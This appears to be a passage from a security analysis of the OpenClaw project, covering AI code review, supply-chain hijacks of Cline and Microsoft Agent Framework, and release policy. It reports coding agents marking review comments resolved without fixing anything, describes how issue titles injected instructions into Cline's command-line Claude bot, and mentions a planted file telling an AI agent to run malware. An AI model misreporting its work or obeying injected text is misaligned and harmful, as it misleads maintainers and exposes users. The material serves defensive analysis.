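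In OpenClaw's spring post, Steinberger also credited static analysis and a smaller core. CodeQL and Semgrep apply the same rules to the 290th change of the day as to the first, which a tired reviewer can't do. In Zhang and colleagues' test, however, their standard rules missed most of the later OpenClaw flaws. Moving features into plugins leaves the maintainers less core code to review, but someone still has to review the plugins because they run inside the gateway.

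### AutoGPT's rules for AI contributors

AutoGPT had around 150 open pull requests in May 2026, many of them written by agents. Nicholas Tindle, its founding AI engineer, told GitHub this was like having someone else pay for the project's computing. In GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, he says better guidelines and a wiki made no difference because coding agents don't look for documentation unless told to. The maintainers therefore put instruction files next to the code they cover, where agents look.

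They backed these up with several requirements:

- **A template.** The instructions warn agents that the project closes any pull request that doesn't follow it. The agents complied before the maintainers had turned on the automation to enforce this.
- **A test plan.** The wording of this part of the template causes an agent to load further instructions, start the program and try out its change.
- **Test coverage.** Tests have to run at least 80% of the backend code.
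- **A signed agreement.** Contributors have to sign a license agreement through a browser login, which agents are bad at. The maintainers close the pull request if nobody has signed after a week.
- **Proof of repair.** Some agents marked review comments as resolved without changing anything, so a reply now has to link to the commit that fixed the problem.

Tindle says AutoGPT now almost never gets pull requests that don't work, though many don't fit the project's plans. These requirements save reviewers time, and OpenClaw could adopt most of them, but they mainly stop careless contributors. A patient attacker can sign an agreement under a false name and write malicious code that passes every test.

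Projects can also refuse outside code. Since February, GitHub has let maintainers restrict pull requests to known collaborators or turn them off (*Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, 2026). It made the restrictions optional because they can shut out newcomers acting in good faith. The developers of SQLite, a widely used database, accept bug reports but no code. OpenClaw's maintainers could refuse code from strangers and lose fewer useful changes than most projects would, since they already rewrite so much of what they receive. They would lose some goodwill, because many people enjoy getting their first change into a famous project, and Steinberger remembers how that felt.

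### How much AI reviewers catch

AI reviewers have improved quickly. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot often missed critical flaws, including well-known ones such as SQL injection, and mostly commented on style and typos. In *CyberDual* (2026), three current models caught 85%, 88% and 91% of the security flaws that AI attackers had planted, and the flaws they missed only partly overlapped.

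A reviewer that catches nine out of ten planted flaws is worth running on every change, and may do better than a maintainer who has only ten minutes. It shouldn't be the only check on the login code. OpenClaw's contributing rules ask contributors to run Codex's review on their changes before submitting them, so an attacker knows at least one of the reviewers a change has to get past.

Results for ordinary bugs are worse. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on 150 code samples. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, found fewer than a third of the known bugs, and only about half of its findings were correct. Adding another model's findings produced more false alarms but few additional bugs. In 19 samples, none of the five models found anything.

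*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that asking models to explain their decisions and suggest fixes could make them accept fewer faulty programs but reject more correct ones. In one case, the share of faulty programs accepted fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the share of correct programs rejected rose from 40% to 50%. If an AI reviewer wrongly objected to 40% of 290 sound changes a day, OpenClaw's maintainers would have 116 false objections to dismiss daily. The study tested whether models could tell if small programs did what their descriptions required, so the rate for security reviews of OpenClaw could be very different.

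A reviewer can also be right to reject vulnerable code but give the wrong reason. The contributor may then fix what the reviewer complained about and leave the vulnerability in place. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) therefore scores a reviewer's decision separately from whether the reviewer identified the vulnerability and supported the finding with evidence.

How much reviewers need to catch depends on how often AI-written code is insecure, and published rates vary widely. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, gave six coding agents 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. The agents wrote working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but the best agent wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*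 (2026) cites a similar rate, 23.8%, for the best combination of agent and model on 105 tasks in C and C++.

These rates don't measure how often ordinary commits contain flaws, because both benchmarks used places where people had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favored cases that were hard to fix. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study of 7,703 files on GitHub attributed to AI tools, in which 12.1% of the Python files had at least one detectable weakness. That is probably closer to the rate for everyday code, although it leaves out flaws that a scanner can't detect.

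Wu and colleagues found that the agents almost never prevented weaknesses that depended on a policy nobody had stated. Suppose a contributor asks a coding agent to let customers check their invoices by chat. The request doesn't mention that customers must not see each other's invoices, and a test with one customer would pass whether or not the code enforced that rule. The finding applies especially well to OpenClaw because many of its published flaws were about who may give the agent orders, which is the kind of rule people forget to state.

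### When similar models write and review the code

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without a separate description of what the code should do can only check the code against itself. A reviewer from the same family as the model that wrote the code will also tend to share its blind spots, because the two models had much of the same training.

Measurements support this up to a point. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the wrong answers would give 33% on a question with four options. Most of these tests used multiple-choice questions, so they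 are only indirect evidence about code review.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of flaws, or 10 in 1,000, get past both. But if the second reviewer misses 60% of the flaws the first one missed, 60 in 1,000 get past both. The second review is still useful, but it catches only 40 of the 100 flaws the first one missed, rather than 90.

OpenClaw relies heavily on models from one company, OpenAI. Steinberger runs many Codex sessions at once, contributors check their own changes with Codex, and Codex Security scans the result. The Trail of Bits engineers also used Codex to search for vulnerabilities. A mistake typical of OpenAI's models could get past all these Codex checks, although the engineers might still catch it themselves.

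AI review therefore lacks the independence a formal security review requires when the same company's models wrote the code. A model from another developer is a partly independent check, and it would be more useful if the maintainers also gave it OpenClaw's written trust model to compare with the code. CodeQL and Semgrep find fewer problems, but they are likely to miss different ones than AI models do because they apply fixed rules. Changes to code that handles credentials should still require approval from a person who didn't write or rewrite them.

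### Merge counts and the xz backdoor

When maintainers can't read every change, they give more weight to who sent it. OpenClaw gave contributors badges based on how many of their pull requests had been merged, and Koc says the maintainers took a high count as a sign that a contributor could be trusted. People then began copying other contributors' pull requests to raise their own counts. The maintainers had to work out which version was the original, and came to treat reputation as something an attacker could fake.

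In the attack on xz, a compression library included in many Linux systems, someone earned a reputation by doing useful work, which takes more effort than faking one by copying. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021 with a harmless patch from a contributor called Jia Tan, who went on to send useful ones. Other accounts, which were probably fake, complained to the maintainer, Lasse Collin, that he was too slow and urged him to hand over the project. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby project and that he had long-term mental health problems.

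By the end of December 2022, Tan could merge code directly. The Intercept (2024) reported that Tan, as co-maintainer, no longer needed anyone's approval. In February 2024, Tan hid a backdoor in binary test files, which reviewers can't read like ordinary code. Tan then published a release with an altered build script that activated the backdoor. It could have let the attacker run commands on some Linux servers without logging in. The engineer Andres Freund discovered it in late March, after it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora.

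Tan took 14 months to go from a first patch to merging code. OpenClaw had 23 maintainers in the spring, and all of them had worked on it for less time than that because the project was less than 14 months old. This isn't evidence against any of them, and some work for established companies, which makes a false identity much harder to keep up. OpenClaw says it now adds maintainers slowly and deliberately and reads every application that a person wrote without AI. But a one-year waiting period would not have stopped Tan, so limiting what any one maintainer can do alone is safer.

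### Two approvals for the most sensitive files

GitHub lets a project protect its main code by blocking merges that don't meet certain conditions. The project can also name code owners, the people responsible for particular files, and require their approval for any change to those files. ClaudeSec's *Branch Protection & CODEOWNERS*, a guide from a small security toolkit, recommends two approvals, including one from a code owner, and a new review whenever someone edits a change after it is approved. That last rule would be especially useful for OpenClaw because its maintainers often rewrite pull requests.

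Such rules would have made the xz attack harder, but some would have done more than others:

| Rule | Likely effect on the xz attack |
|---|---|
| Two approvals besides the author's | Tan would have needed two other people, but xz had only one other maintainer |
| A code owner for test files and build scripts | Collin would have had to approve the binary files, though he might have accepted them as ordinary test data |
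| Releases built automatically from the public code | The altered build script existed only in the release package, so it would not have reached users that way |
| No publishing rights for new maintainers | Tan made a first release less than three months after starting to merge code |
| A second person's approval for changes to security contacts | Tan could not alone have redirected automated bug reports to an address of Tan's choosing |

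OpenClaw has some of these protections. Its *Repository Guidelines* (2026) records that Koc assigned sensitive files to security owners on 14 March and added instructions to keep coding agents away from them. Outside contributors may edit those files only if an owner has asked for the change or is already reviewing it with them. The file that names the owners also needs an owner. Extra CODEOWNERS's *Threat model*, written for a tool that manages such approvals, warns that a contributor could otherwise edit the policy in a pull request to authorize that same pull request.

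Five days after Koc's change, one researcher sent OpenClaw eight security reports, each with a proposed fix. The blogger oolong-tea-2026 points out in *Eight Critical Bugs, One Day* that some of the flaws appeared only when particular settings were combined. A reviewer who knew only one of the settings could have missed them. Fixes like these also need the owners' attention because a repair to the login code could come from an honest researcher or from someone like Tan.

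Requiring two approvals for every commit would be unworkable at OpenClaw's pace, but requiring them for a small share is manageable. If one commit in 20 touches a sensitive file, that makes about 15 a day. If two reviewers each spent half an hour on every one, the reviews would take about 100 hours a week, or roughly 40% of the six engineers' time. The other commits would get tests, AI review and one maintainer's judgment. The engineers would have to choose the list of sensitive files carefully, because some may look harmless. One of the three files involved in the January link flaw only saved an address.

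## Can attackers publish in the project's name?

Requiring two approvals for sensitive files protects users only if every release comes from the approved code. Anyone with publishing access can skip the pull request, the reviewers and the tests, and send users their own package. Attackers did this to Cline in February 2026 and to Microsoft Agent Framework in November.

### What the right to publish is worth

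The freelancer's mail token gives access to only one mailbox, but an attacker who could publish OpenClaw could run code on every computer that installs the next version, alongside any tokens the owner keeps there. Cline's developers had celebrated five million installs shortly before the attack. If 1% of those copies had updated within an hour of a malicious release, the attacker would have reached 50,000 installations. Programmers' computers often also hold publishing tokens for other projects, which the attacker could then steal.

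The npm registry and PyPI, its counterpart for Python software, accept releases in much the same way. The publisher uploads a finished package with a name, a version number and a credential. The registry checks that the credential allows publishing under that name and that the version is new, then offers the package to everyone. It doesn't normally check that the package matches the project's public code or that a second maintainer approved it, so a project's npm package can be malicious even when its code on GitHub is clean.

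Many projects have given their build server a stored token that lets it publish without anyone present. An attacker who copies the token can usually publish from anywhere until the token expires or someone revokes it.

### Cline's bot and the nightly build

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an AI bot to answer new issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can post. The bot gave Anthropic's model Claude access to a command line, according to Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026, *Post-mortem*). Each issue's title became part of Claude's instructions, so a stranger could write a title that led Claude to run the stranger's program. Security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, *Clinejection*) tried this on a copy of the project, and it worked every time.

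The maintainers had let the bot read Cline's code but not change it, and the only secret directly within its reach was a key for the model. But GitHub gives all of a project's automated jobs access to a cache, a temporary store that saves them from downloading the same files again. Cline's nightly release job took some of its components from this cache. An attacker who controlled the bot could replace those components, wait for the nightly build and copy the publishing tokens when it ran. Khan notes that a month before Cline added the bot, GitHub had changed how it cleared old files from the cache, which made such replacements much easier.

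The stolen tokens for nightly test versions could also publish a version to every user. Two stores for editor extensions, the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single extension. On npm, Cline used one package name for both nightly and stable versions of its command-line program.

Cline later told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had helped reduce the exposure. But that rule applied only to Cline's own release process, which a thief with the token could bypass.

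### Thirty-nine days without a fix

Khan reported the problem on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He emailed a Cline developer on 8 January, wrote to the chief executive on 18 January and emailed again on 7 February. The only response was a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes.

Cline advertised compliance with SOC 2, a standard under which outside auditors examine a company's security controls. Khan remarked that one might expect such a company to monitor its security inbox.

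Someone else may have broken in by then. Khan found that Cline's nightly builds had failed strangely between 31 January and 3 February, and the failures resembled the traces of an attack tool he had written and released. He couldn't tell whether a criminal or another researcher had caused them, or whether that person had come in through the bot, though it was the most obvious route. If the thief copied the tokens on those days, Cline had already had Khan's report for about a month and could probably have prevented the theft by turning off the bot. Khan's post can't have caused the failures, because he published it after they happened, but his tool may have made the attack easier.

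After removing the bot, Cline's staff replaced its publishing tokens, but for npm they deleted the wrong one. They checked a page that listed the organization's tokens, but it did not show the exposed token, so none appeared to be active. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline. Khan forwarded the warning, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old token.

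At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish cline@2.3.0. According to Rizwan, the program itself was unchanged, but the package now also installed OpenClaw. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. The blog post *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of developer machines affected may be lower than the title states, because some downloads may have been repeats or automated builds.

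Rizwan is too generous in writing that OpenClaw poses no security risk. Two days later, Microsoft advised people not to run it on an ordinary personal or work computer. Still, a fresh copy has no mailbox or payment account connected, so the release probably did little harm. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* also rates the impact as low. But the attacker could have used the same token to distribute a program that stole passwords.

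Several decisions made the attack possible, and a review or a simple rule could have changed each of them:

| Cline's decision | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| Give a command line to a bot that reads strangers' text | A security review of new automation, or a ban on this combination |
| Let the nightly release reuse cached files | A rule that jobs with publishing tokens start from clean files |
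| Publish nightly and stable versions under the same name | A separate name and publisher for nightly versions |
| Leave a security report unanswered | A named person on duty, with a deadline for the first reply |
| Rely on a web page to confirm that the token was gone | A test of the old token itself |
| Keep a long-lived npm token | Publishing only through short-lived tokens |

Any one of these measures would probably have prevented the release of cline@2.3.0. None of the mistakes was in the program that Cline's users run, so a formal review of that program alone would have missed them. A useful review also has to cover build jobs, tokens and the handling of security reports. OpenClaw's review plan included its build and release process, but it is unclear from ClawBeat's summary of the later audit whether Trail of Bits examined that process.

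Cline has since stopped using cached files in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and its staff must now check that a revoked token no longer works. At the time of the post-mortem, Cline was also arranging for outside security firms to audit its build systems. These are the right repairs, but Khan had recommended the cache change before the attack.

### Two malicious releases from a Microsoft account of events

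Microsoft has far more money and security staff than Cline, but on 17 November 2026 someone published two malicious versions of its Agent Framework on PyPI. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* gives the upload times as 20:35 UTC for version 1.26.1 and 21:08 for 1.26.2. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that PyPI quarantined them, blocking installation, after about 31 and 8 minutes respectively. The attacker was therefore able to upload the second version about two minutes after PyPI had blocked the first, because blocking a package doesn't revoke the right to upload another.

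Both versions contained a program that stole credentials. It ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the framework. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* reports that the program searched credential files and up to 300 other running programs, then tried to get new tokens from cloud services. The framework kept working normally, so users had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

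It is unclear how much the attacker obtained. According to KBY Technologies, the security company JFrog found that one of the token requests was malformed and would have failed. JFrog also found that the address receiving the stolen data was rejecting some traffic, so some of the data may never have arrived.

The two malicious versions probably had few downloads. The package averages about 190,000 downloads a month, or roughly 170 in the 39 minutes they were available. Fadilpašić estimates about 150. Both figures are far below Cline's 4,000, but each installation could do much more damage. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* warns that automated builds were the most exposed. Many such builds install the newest version that meets a loose requirement, and they often have access to cloud accounts. Builds that required exactly version 1.26.0 would not have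 installed either malicious version.

Microsoft has explained what happened more fully than why it happened. On 25 November, Taylor apologized for closing the project's code repository and called the closure a necessary precaution (*Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, 2026). Microsoft confirmed that someone had uploaded both versions without authorization. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reports that only the Python package that installs the rest of the framework was affected. Microsoft reopened the repository on 30 November and said the malicious code had been in the published packages, not in the source, according to Eurasia Review's *AI Writes The Code, Who Controls The Update?*

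None of the security companies whose reports Help Net Security covered could explain how the attacker got the right to publish. According to KBY Technologies, Microsoft had not explained it by 22 November either. The Register suggested that someone had broken into an administrator's account, but nobody had confirmed this. Without a known cause, outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft lacked a basic defense or the attacker got around a good one.

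An earlier attack on Microsoft is better understood. Within 35 minutes on 19 May, someone uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft package for running long tasks. StepSecurity found no matching releases or build runs in the project's repository. According to Upwind, the project published with a reusable token, which the attacker may have stolen.

In June, attackers used the same contributor's account to plant malicious files in Microsoft's repositories. StepSecurity describes one file with instructions for an AI coding agent to run the malware as part of setting up the project, and another that could run it when a programmer opened the folder. Unlike in the other attacks, the source itself was malicious, so people could be infected without installing a package. GitHub disabled 73 repositories. Microsoft seems never to have replaced the secrets stolen in May, according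 to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*. If so, it made much the same mistake as Cline.

These cases show that a wealthy owner can lose control of its releases more than once in a year. Microsoft publishes a great many packages and attracts more attackers, so the cases don't show that it is more careless than a small project. They also don't show that staff and money are useless. In November, outside security companies caught the malicious versions and PyPI blocked them, so the shorter exposure isn't good evidence of Microsoft's skill. Cline's release was also harder to recognize as an attack, because it contained no malware and only installed a well-known program.

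### Trusted publishing and its limits

With trusted publishing, a project no longer needs to store a publishing token. The maintainers tell the registry which repository and build workflow may publish their package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed statement identifying it. The registry verifies the signature, checks that the details match what the maintainers specified, and then gives the workflow temporary permission to upload.

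Cline seems to have adopted trusted publishing before the attack without removing its older, token-based method. StepSecurity found that an automated workflow had published the legitimate releases, whereas a user account published version 2.3.0 by hand. Endor Labs concluded that the attacker used a long-lived token to bypass trusted publishing. Rizwan, however, lists using only trusted publishing among the improvements made after the attack. These accounts are consistent if the old token still worked after Cline adopted trusted publishing.

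OpenClaw already uses trusted publishing for its core package, so an outside reviewer should check whether anyone can still publish it with an older token or a direct maintainer login. If so, the project has the same gap as Cline.

Trusted publishing would not necessarily have stopped an attacker who controlled Cline's nightly build. If Cline had authorized that build to publish, the attacker could have used its temporary permission to upload a malicious version. But the attacker would have had to do so during the build and could not have reused the token two weeks later. Some attackers are already looking for short-lived credentials. According to Help Net Security, the second malicious version of Agent Framework tried to obtain identity tokens from GitHub's build service, though nobody has confirmed that it got any.

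### Logins, approvals and signatures

Hardware-backed login protects maintainers' accounts from phishing. A small device holds the maintainer's secret key and signs login requests only for the genuine website, so a fake login page gets nothing that works on npm. But a stolen publishing token usually works without a login, so the device would have made no difference if the attacker had taken Cline's token from the nightly build. Malware on a maintainer's computer can also use the session once the maintainer has logged in.

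Requiring a second approver makes it harder for one dishonest or deceived maintainer to publish a bad release. This works only if the second person compares the finished package with the approved code, because a version number and passing tests reveal very little. The rule also has to cover every way to publish, which Cline's did not. Having the registry itself withhold a release until two people had approved it would be safest.

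Approving every nightly version this way would be tedious, and people would soon approve them without looking. The op-ed in Eurasia Review suggests letting routine releases proceed under an agreed policy and requiring independent approval for exceptions with serious consequences. It also argues that an AI agent responsible for a change shouldn't be able to waive tests or extend its own right to release. That seems sensible for OpenClaw, where bots already review and merge some changes. Any version that changes how the program handles credentials should need the second approval.

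A signed tag marks the exact version of the code that a maintainer chose for a release and shows whose key signed it. Even unsigned tags could have helped in the durabletask attack, because a monitoring program could have noticed that three new packages had no matching tags and warned the maintainers. But registries generally don't require tags, so someone has to check for them. The signature also covers only the source code, not the package, which an attacker can alter during the build. Anyone who steals the signing key can also sign malicious code.

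### Where a package came from and whether it is safe

Build provenance is a signed record of the repository, code version and workflow that produced a package. According to StepSecurity, Cline's legitimate releases had this record, but version 2.3.0 did not. The missing record was a clear warning, but most users would never have seen it because installers generally accept packages without provenance. Provenance protects users only if their software refuses packages that lack it or if someone monitors each release.

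Provenance also can't show whether the code is safe. For example, a contributor might send OpenClaw a useful change that retries failed requests to the mail provider, but includes a line that sends a copy of the mail token to a stranger's server along with an error report. If a tired maintainer misses the line and merges the change, the official workflow builds the package with correct provenance. The freelancer can check the provenance before installing and confirm that the package comes from OpenClaw, but the stranger can still get his token and take over his mailbox.

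Investigators could later use the record to trace the package to the change that introduced the line. In the xz attack, such a record would have exposed the altered build script but not the binary test files, which were in the public code.

Digital signatures have the same limitation. Eurasia Review gives the example of SolarWinds, whose customers received updates containing a backdoor in 2020. The updates had valid signatures and came from the company's own website.

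### Waiting before installing

Users can avoid many hijacked releases by waiting to install new versions. Some package managers can ignore versions published within the last day or week. A one-day delay would have kept cline@2.3.0 and both malicious versions of Agent Framework off the computers of users who didn't override it.

Malware can still be discovered if everyone waits to install a new release, because security companies inspect new packages without waiting for users to report problems. Three of them caught the malicious versions of Agent Framework. But scanners can miss code that does nothing suspicious at first, and a day's delay wouldn't have helped against the xz backdoor, which went unnoticed for about a month.

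Waiting also delays security fixes. Someone who had waited a week to install the ClawJacked fix would have remained exposed while attackers could read how the flaw worked. A reasonable compromise is to wait a day before installing ordinary versions and install urgent security fixes immediately. Attackers can describe a malicious version as an urgent fix, so it is safer to check first for a matching advisory in the project's repository, where a thief with only an npm token normally can't publish one.

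The damage also depends on what a malicious release can reach. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that build systems should use credentials that expire within an hour and block connections to unapproved addresses. He also recommends installing packages from an internal collection of approved versions. The freelancer has no such collection, but if he gives the agent its own computer and tokens with limited permissions, a hijacked release can't issue refunds or read the files on his everyday laptop.

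## Do tested fixes reach users?

A fix protects the freelancer only after he installs it. Before that, the maintainers have to test, package and publish it without breaking anything else. OpenClaw's maintainers got much better at this during 2026, but there is little good evidence about how quickly users update.

### From one person's computer to a written policy

Until January 2026, Steinberger was OpenClaw's only maintainer and made every release decision himself, according to Li and colleagues. Under the project's instructions from that month, whoever makes the release is to log in to npm and publish the package by hand.

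By March, pushing a tag to the repository started publication automatically. OpenClaw's *Release Checklist* required the ordinary tests and a quick installation test, but tests in which a newly installed agent carried out real tasks were optional. Parts of the checklist read like instructions to a coding agent, which was supposed to start the checks as soon as "the operator" asked for a release. Stable versions went straight to npm's "latest" label, which determines which version people get if they don't specify one. The checklist also explained how to move a tag to different code after a late fix, so people who looked up the same version in the repository on different days could have found different code.

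In May, OpenClaw sent stable versions to beta testers by default, and the maintainers moved the "latest" label afterwards. One of the new checks made sure that the package contained the web dashboard, because the project had once shipped an empty one. The October policy is stricter again:

| | March 2026 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What publication requires | A tag that matches the version number | A successful trial run | Full validation and a signed tag |
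| Who gets a stable version first | Everyone on the stable channel | Usually beta testers | Normally beta testers |
| Long-running "soak" tests | None listed | Optional | Required |
| Failed tests of the agent's behavior | No rule | Do not block the release | Block it, if the run includes them |
| Moving a tag to other code | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

### One release under the October policy

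OpenClaw's policy uses version 2026.9.6 as an example. The maintainers put that version's code on a separate release branch and choose one exact commit to test. Other work continues on the main branch, and failing tests there don't delay the release.

The full validation covers nine combinations of installing and upgrading the gateway on Linux, Windows and macOS. It also tests plugins and runs the agent with live models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A stable release must also pass performance tests and soak tests. Soak tests run longer or repeat many more cases, which can reveal problems that a short test misses. In May, the soak tests included upgrades from every stable version since 2026.4.23. Testing upgrades helps fixes reach users, because someone whose gateway broke during the last upgrade will probably put off the next one.

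A test that keeps failing blocks an OpenClaw release, and so does one that the maintainers skipped or canceled. If canceled tests didn't block releases, a maintainer could cancel a failing test and publish anyway. By late November, the maintainers had added a narrow exception for tests that depend on Telegram or a model provider, since an outage there may have nothing to do with OpenClaw. Under OpenClaw's *Evidence to keep*, a waiver must name the exact version, test and reason, and someone must review it. No tests are waived by default, and failed installation, upgrade, soak and performance tests cannot be waived.

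Before publication, the workflow rejects any release tag without a valid signature. It then publishes the exact file that passed the tests. If the maintainers rebuilt the package, a tampered cache like the one that exposed Cline could add untested code to the second build. A final version has to meet the stable requirements even if it goes to beta testers first. When the maintainers are satisfied, they move the "latest" label to that version.

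Published versions do not change, so a correction released the day after 2026.9.6 would be numbered 2026.9.6-1. Anyone investigating 2026.9.6 months later could still examine the file that users installed.

In May, the project already used trusted publishing for the package itself, but moving the label still required a stored npm token, which the maintainers kept in a private repository. Anyone who stole the token could probably have used it to point new users to an old version with known flaws. The October policy leaves credential handling to a private guide, so outsiders can't tell whether the token still exists.

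Outsiders can check more of the testing. Each release on GitHub includes its validation results, and the policy warns readers not to count skipped tests as passes. A company's security team could use these records to check whether the maintainers followed their own rules for a particular version.

### Why the tested code does not approve itself

For every release, the maintainers record which code they tested, which tests they ran, and which tools checked the results and published the package. The tests normally come from the same commit as the code. The publishing tools come from a version of the project that the maintainers trust independently.

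Suppose a contributor hides a line in the release script that marks every test as passed. If each release used its own copy of the script, the release containing that line would pass even if its tests failed. With separate tools, the line has no effect on that release. For the line to work, the attacker would also have to get it into the trusted tools, and a maintainer would have to select that version.

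Separating testing from publishing also saves work. If publishing fails over an expired login, for example, the maintainers can repair the publishing tools and continue without repeating the tests, because the tested code hasn't changed. If they change the code or its tests, they must run the tests again.

However, the tests come from the same commit as the code, so a contributor could weaken a login check and its test in one change, and the code would still pass. The trusted tools record beforehand which tests have to run, so they should detect a missing test, but probably not one that no longer checks anything. The security owners who approve changes to the login code should also have to approve changes to its tests.

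### Known flaws in other people's packages

Researchers regularly publish advisories about flaws in the packages that OpenClaw depends on. Under the October policy, these advisories never delay a release, whatever their severity. The release checks record every finding as a warning, and the maintainers fix the flaw in the main code after the release. Known malware in a dependency does stop a release.

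A maintainer could defend this by pointing out that users often have the flawed package already. Suppose a release is about to fix another login bug like ClawJacked when an advisory appears for a package that draws charts. Delaying the release would leave users with both flaws instead of one. Many advisories also concern functions that the program never uses. Malware is different because it can steal credentials as soon as someone installs it, without an attacker having to find a way in.

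This defense fails when the new release itself introduces the vulnerable package, because users would have been safer with the old version. The policy makes no exception for that case and sets no deadline for the later fix. It also applies the same rule to a critical flaw in a package that reads strangers' emails and a minor flaw in the charts. Before version 2026.8.1, users of the regular release line waited nearly seven weeks for a new version.

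A narrower rule would stop a release only if it introduced a serious known flaw. OpenClaw publishes a detailed list of dependencies with each release, so a script could compare the new list with the previous one. The maintainers could still publish the ClawJacked-style fix despite the flaw in the chart package, and they would seldom have to delay a release.

The malware check is useful, but it stops only malware that someone has already identified. PyPI took about half an hour to block the first malicious version of Microsoft's Agent Framework, and a release made in that time could have included it.

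### A month of fixes without new features

People who want security fixes often have to accept many other changes with them. OpenClaw's detailed notes for version 2.0, *v2026.8.1*, cover 17,675 pull requests and commits. Extended-stable releases are for people who would rather install fewer changes at once.

The first release in this channel was 2026.6.33. According to OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS*, the maintainers started from version 2026.6.11 and added security and reliability fixes from later releases. Each month they start a new release line at patch number 33, then raise that number by one for each further set of fixes. Users of the channel could get the fixes from the Trail of Bits audit in version 2026.7.33 without moving to 2.0.

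The maintainers promised to support each line until the next one appeared, and for at least a month. Mature projects offer much more. Node.js, which runs OpenClaw's JavaScript code, provides critical fixes for 30 months after a version enters long-term support:

| | OpenClaw extended-stable | Node.js long-term support |
|---|---|---|
| Promised support | At least one month | 30 months |
| Time to move to the next line | None guaranteed | 18 months from Node 22 to Node 24 |

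The lack of overlap may cause more trouble than the short support period. A company that tests the new line for two weeks before switching has to run the old one without promised fixes. The October policy retires lines monthly and doesn't repeat the one-month minimum. OpenClaw's November version lets the maintainers publish another fix for a retired line, but only if they explicitly decide to.

The short support period is reasonable because fixing an old version means adapting the repair to code that may differ greatly from the current code. At 290 commits a day, a line supported for 30 months would end up about 265,000 commits behind the main code, and a small team couldn't maintain many such lines. The maintainers describe extended-stable as a step towards long-term support, which seems accurate. Supporting each line for two months, so that it overlapped with the next, would be a modest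 and useful second step.

The channel covers the gateway, the official npm plugins and Docker images, but not the Mac and phone apps. Installing the package with the usual npm command doesn't select the channel for later updates, so the freelancer would have to select it separately.

### Which versions people run

The best evidence on who updates comes from early February, just after the fix for the January link flaw. The gateway's web control page showed the program's name in its title, and the name had changed twice in the preceding days. A gateway whose page had an old title was therefore almost certainly running a version without the fix.

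*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), published on 3 February by the scanning company Hunt.io, found 17,470 such pages on the public internet. Of these, 68.9% had the title Clawdbot, 22.3% Moltbot and only 8.8% OpenClaw. The article wrongly describes the three names as separate programs. Its published search has no date limit, so some results may predate the fix.

SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, published a larger scan six days later. About 78% of the installations still had one of the older names, and Techzine reported that most ran versions from before the fix. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* puts the vulnerable share at 35.4%, whereas Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* puts it at 63%. The two figures may cover different flaws or come from different stages of a scan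 that was still growing. The old names are simpler evidence, and they suggest that a large majority of these installations had not been updated within ten days of the fix.

The npm package was called clawdbot in January and openclaw by March. The name change may have delayed some users' updates, because someone who kept updating the old package could have missed the new one.

Measuring this from outside has since become harder. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41335* (2026) records that before version 2026.3.31, strangers could read an installation's version number from data that the control page loaded. The maintainers were right to treat this as a flaw, because it helped attackers choose targets. But fixing it may be why later scans provide so little information about versions.

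### How many installations are exposed

Later scans mostly counted gateways that anyone on the internet could reach. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* cites an end-of-January count by the scanning company Censys. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports another search of Censys's data in March and also cites a higher February count by SecurityScorecard. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) gives two May counts from the search engines Shodan and ZoomEye.

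| Date in 2026 | Scanner | Exposed installations |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | More than 21,000 |
| 3 February (published) | Hunt.io | 17,470 |
| 9 February (published) | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 |
| February peak | SecurityScorecard | 135,000 |
| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 |
| May | Shodan | About 65,000 |
| May | ZoomEye | About 180,000 |

Adding the two May figures gives 245,000, but this may count many machines twice. Both services search the same public internet for the same program, so the right sum is

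distinct installations = Shodan + ZoomEye − installations found by both

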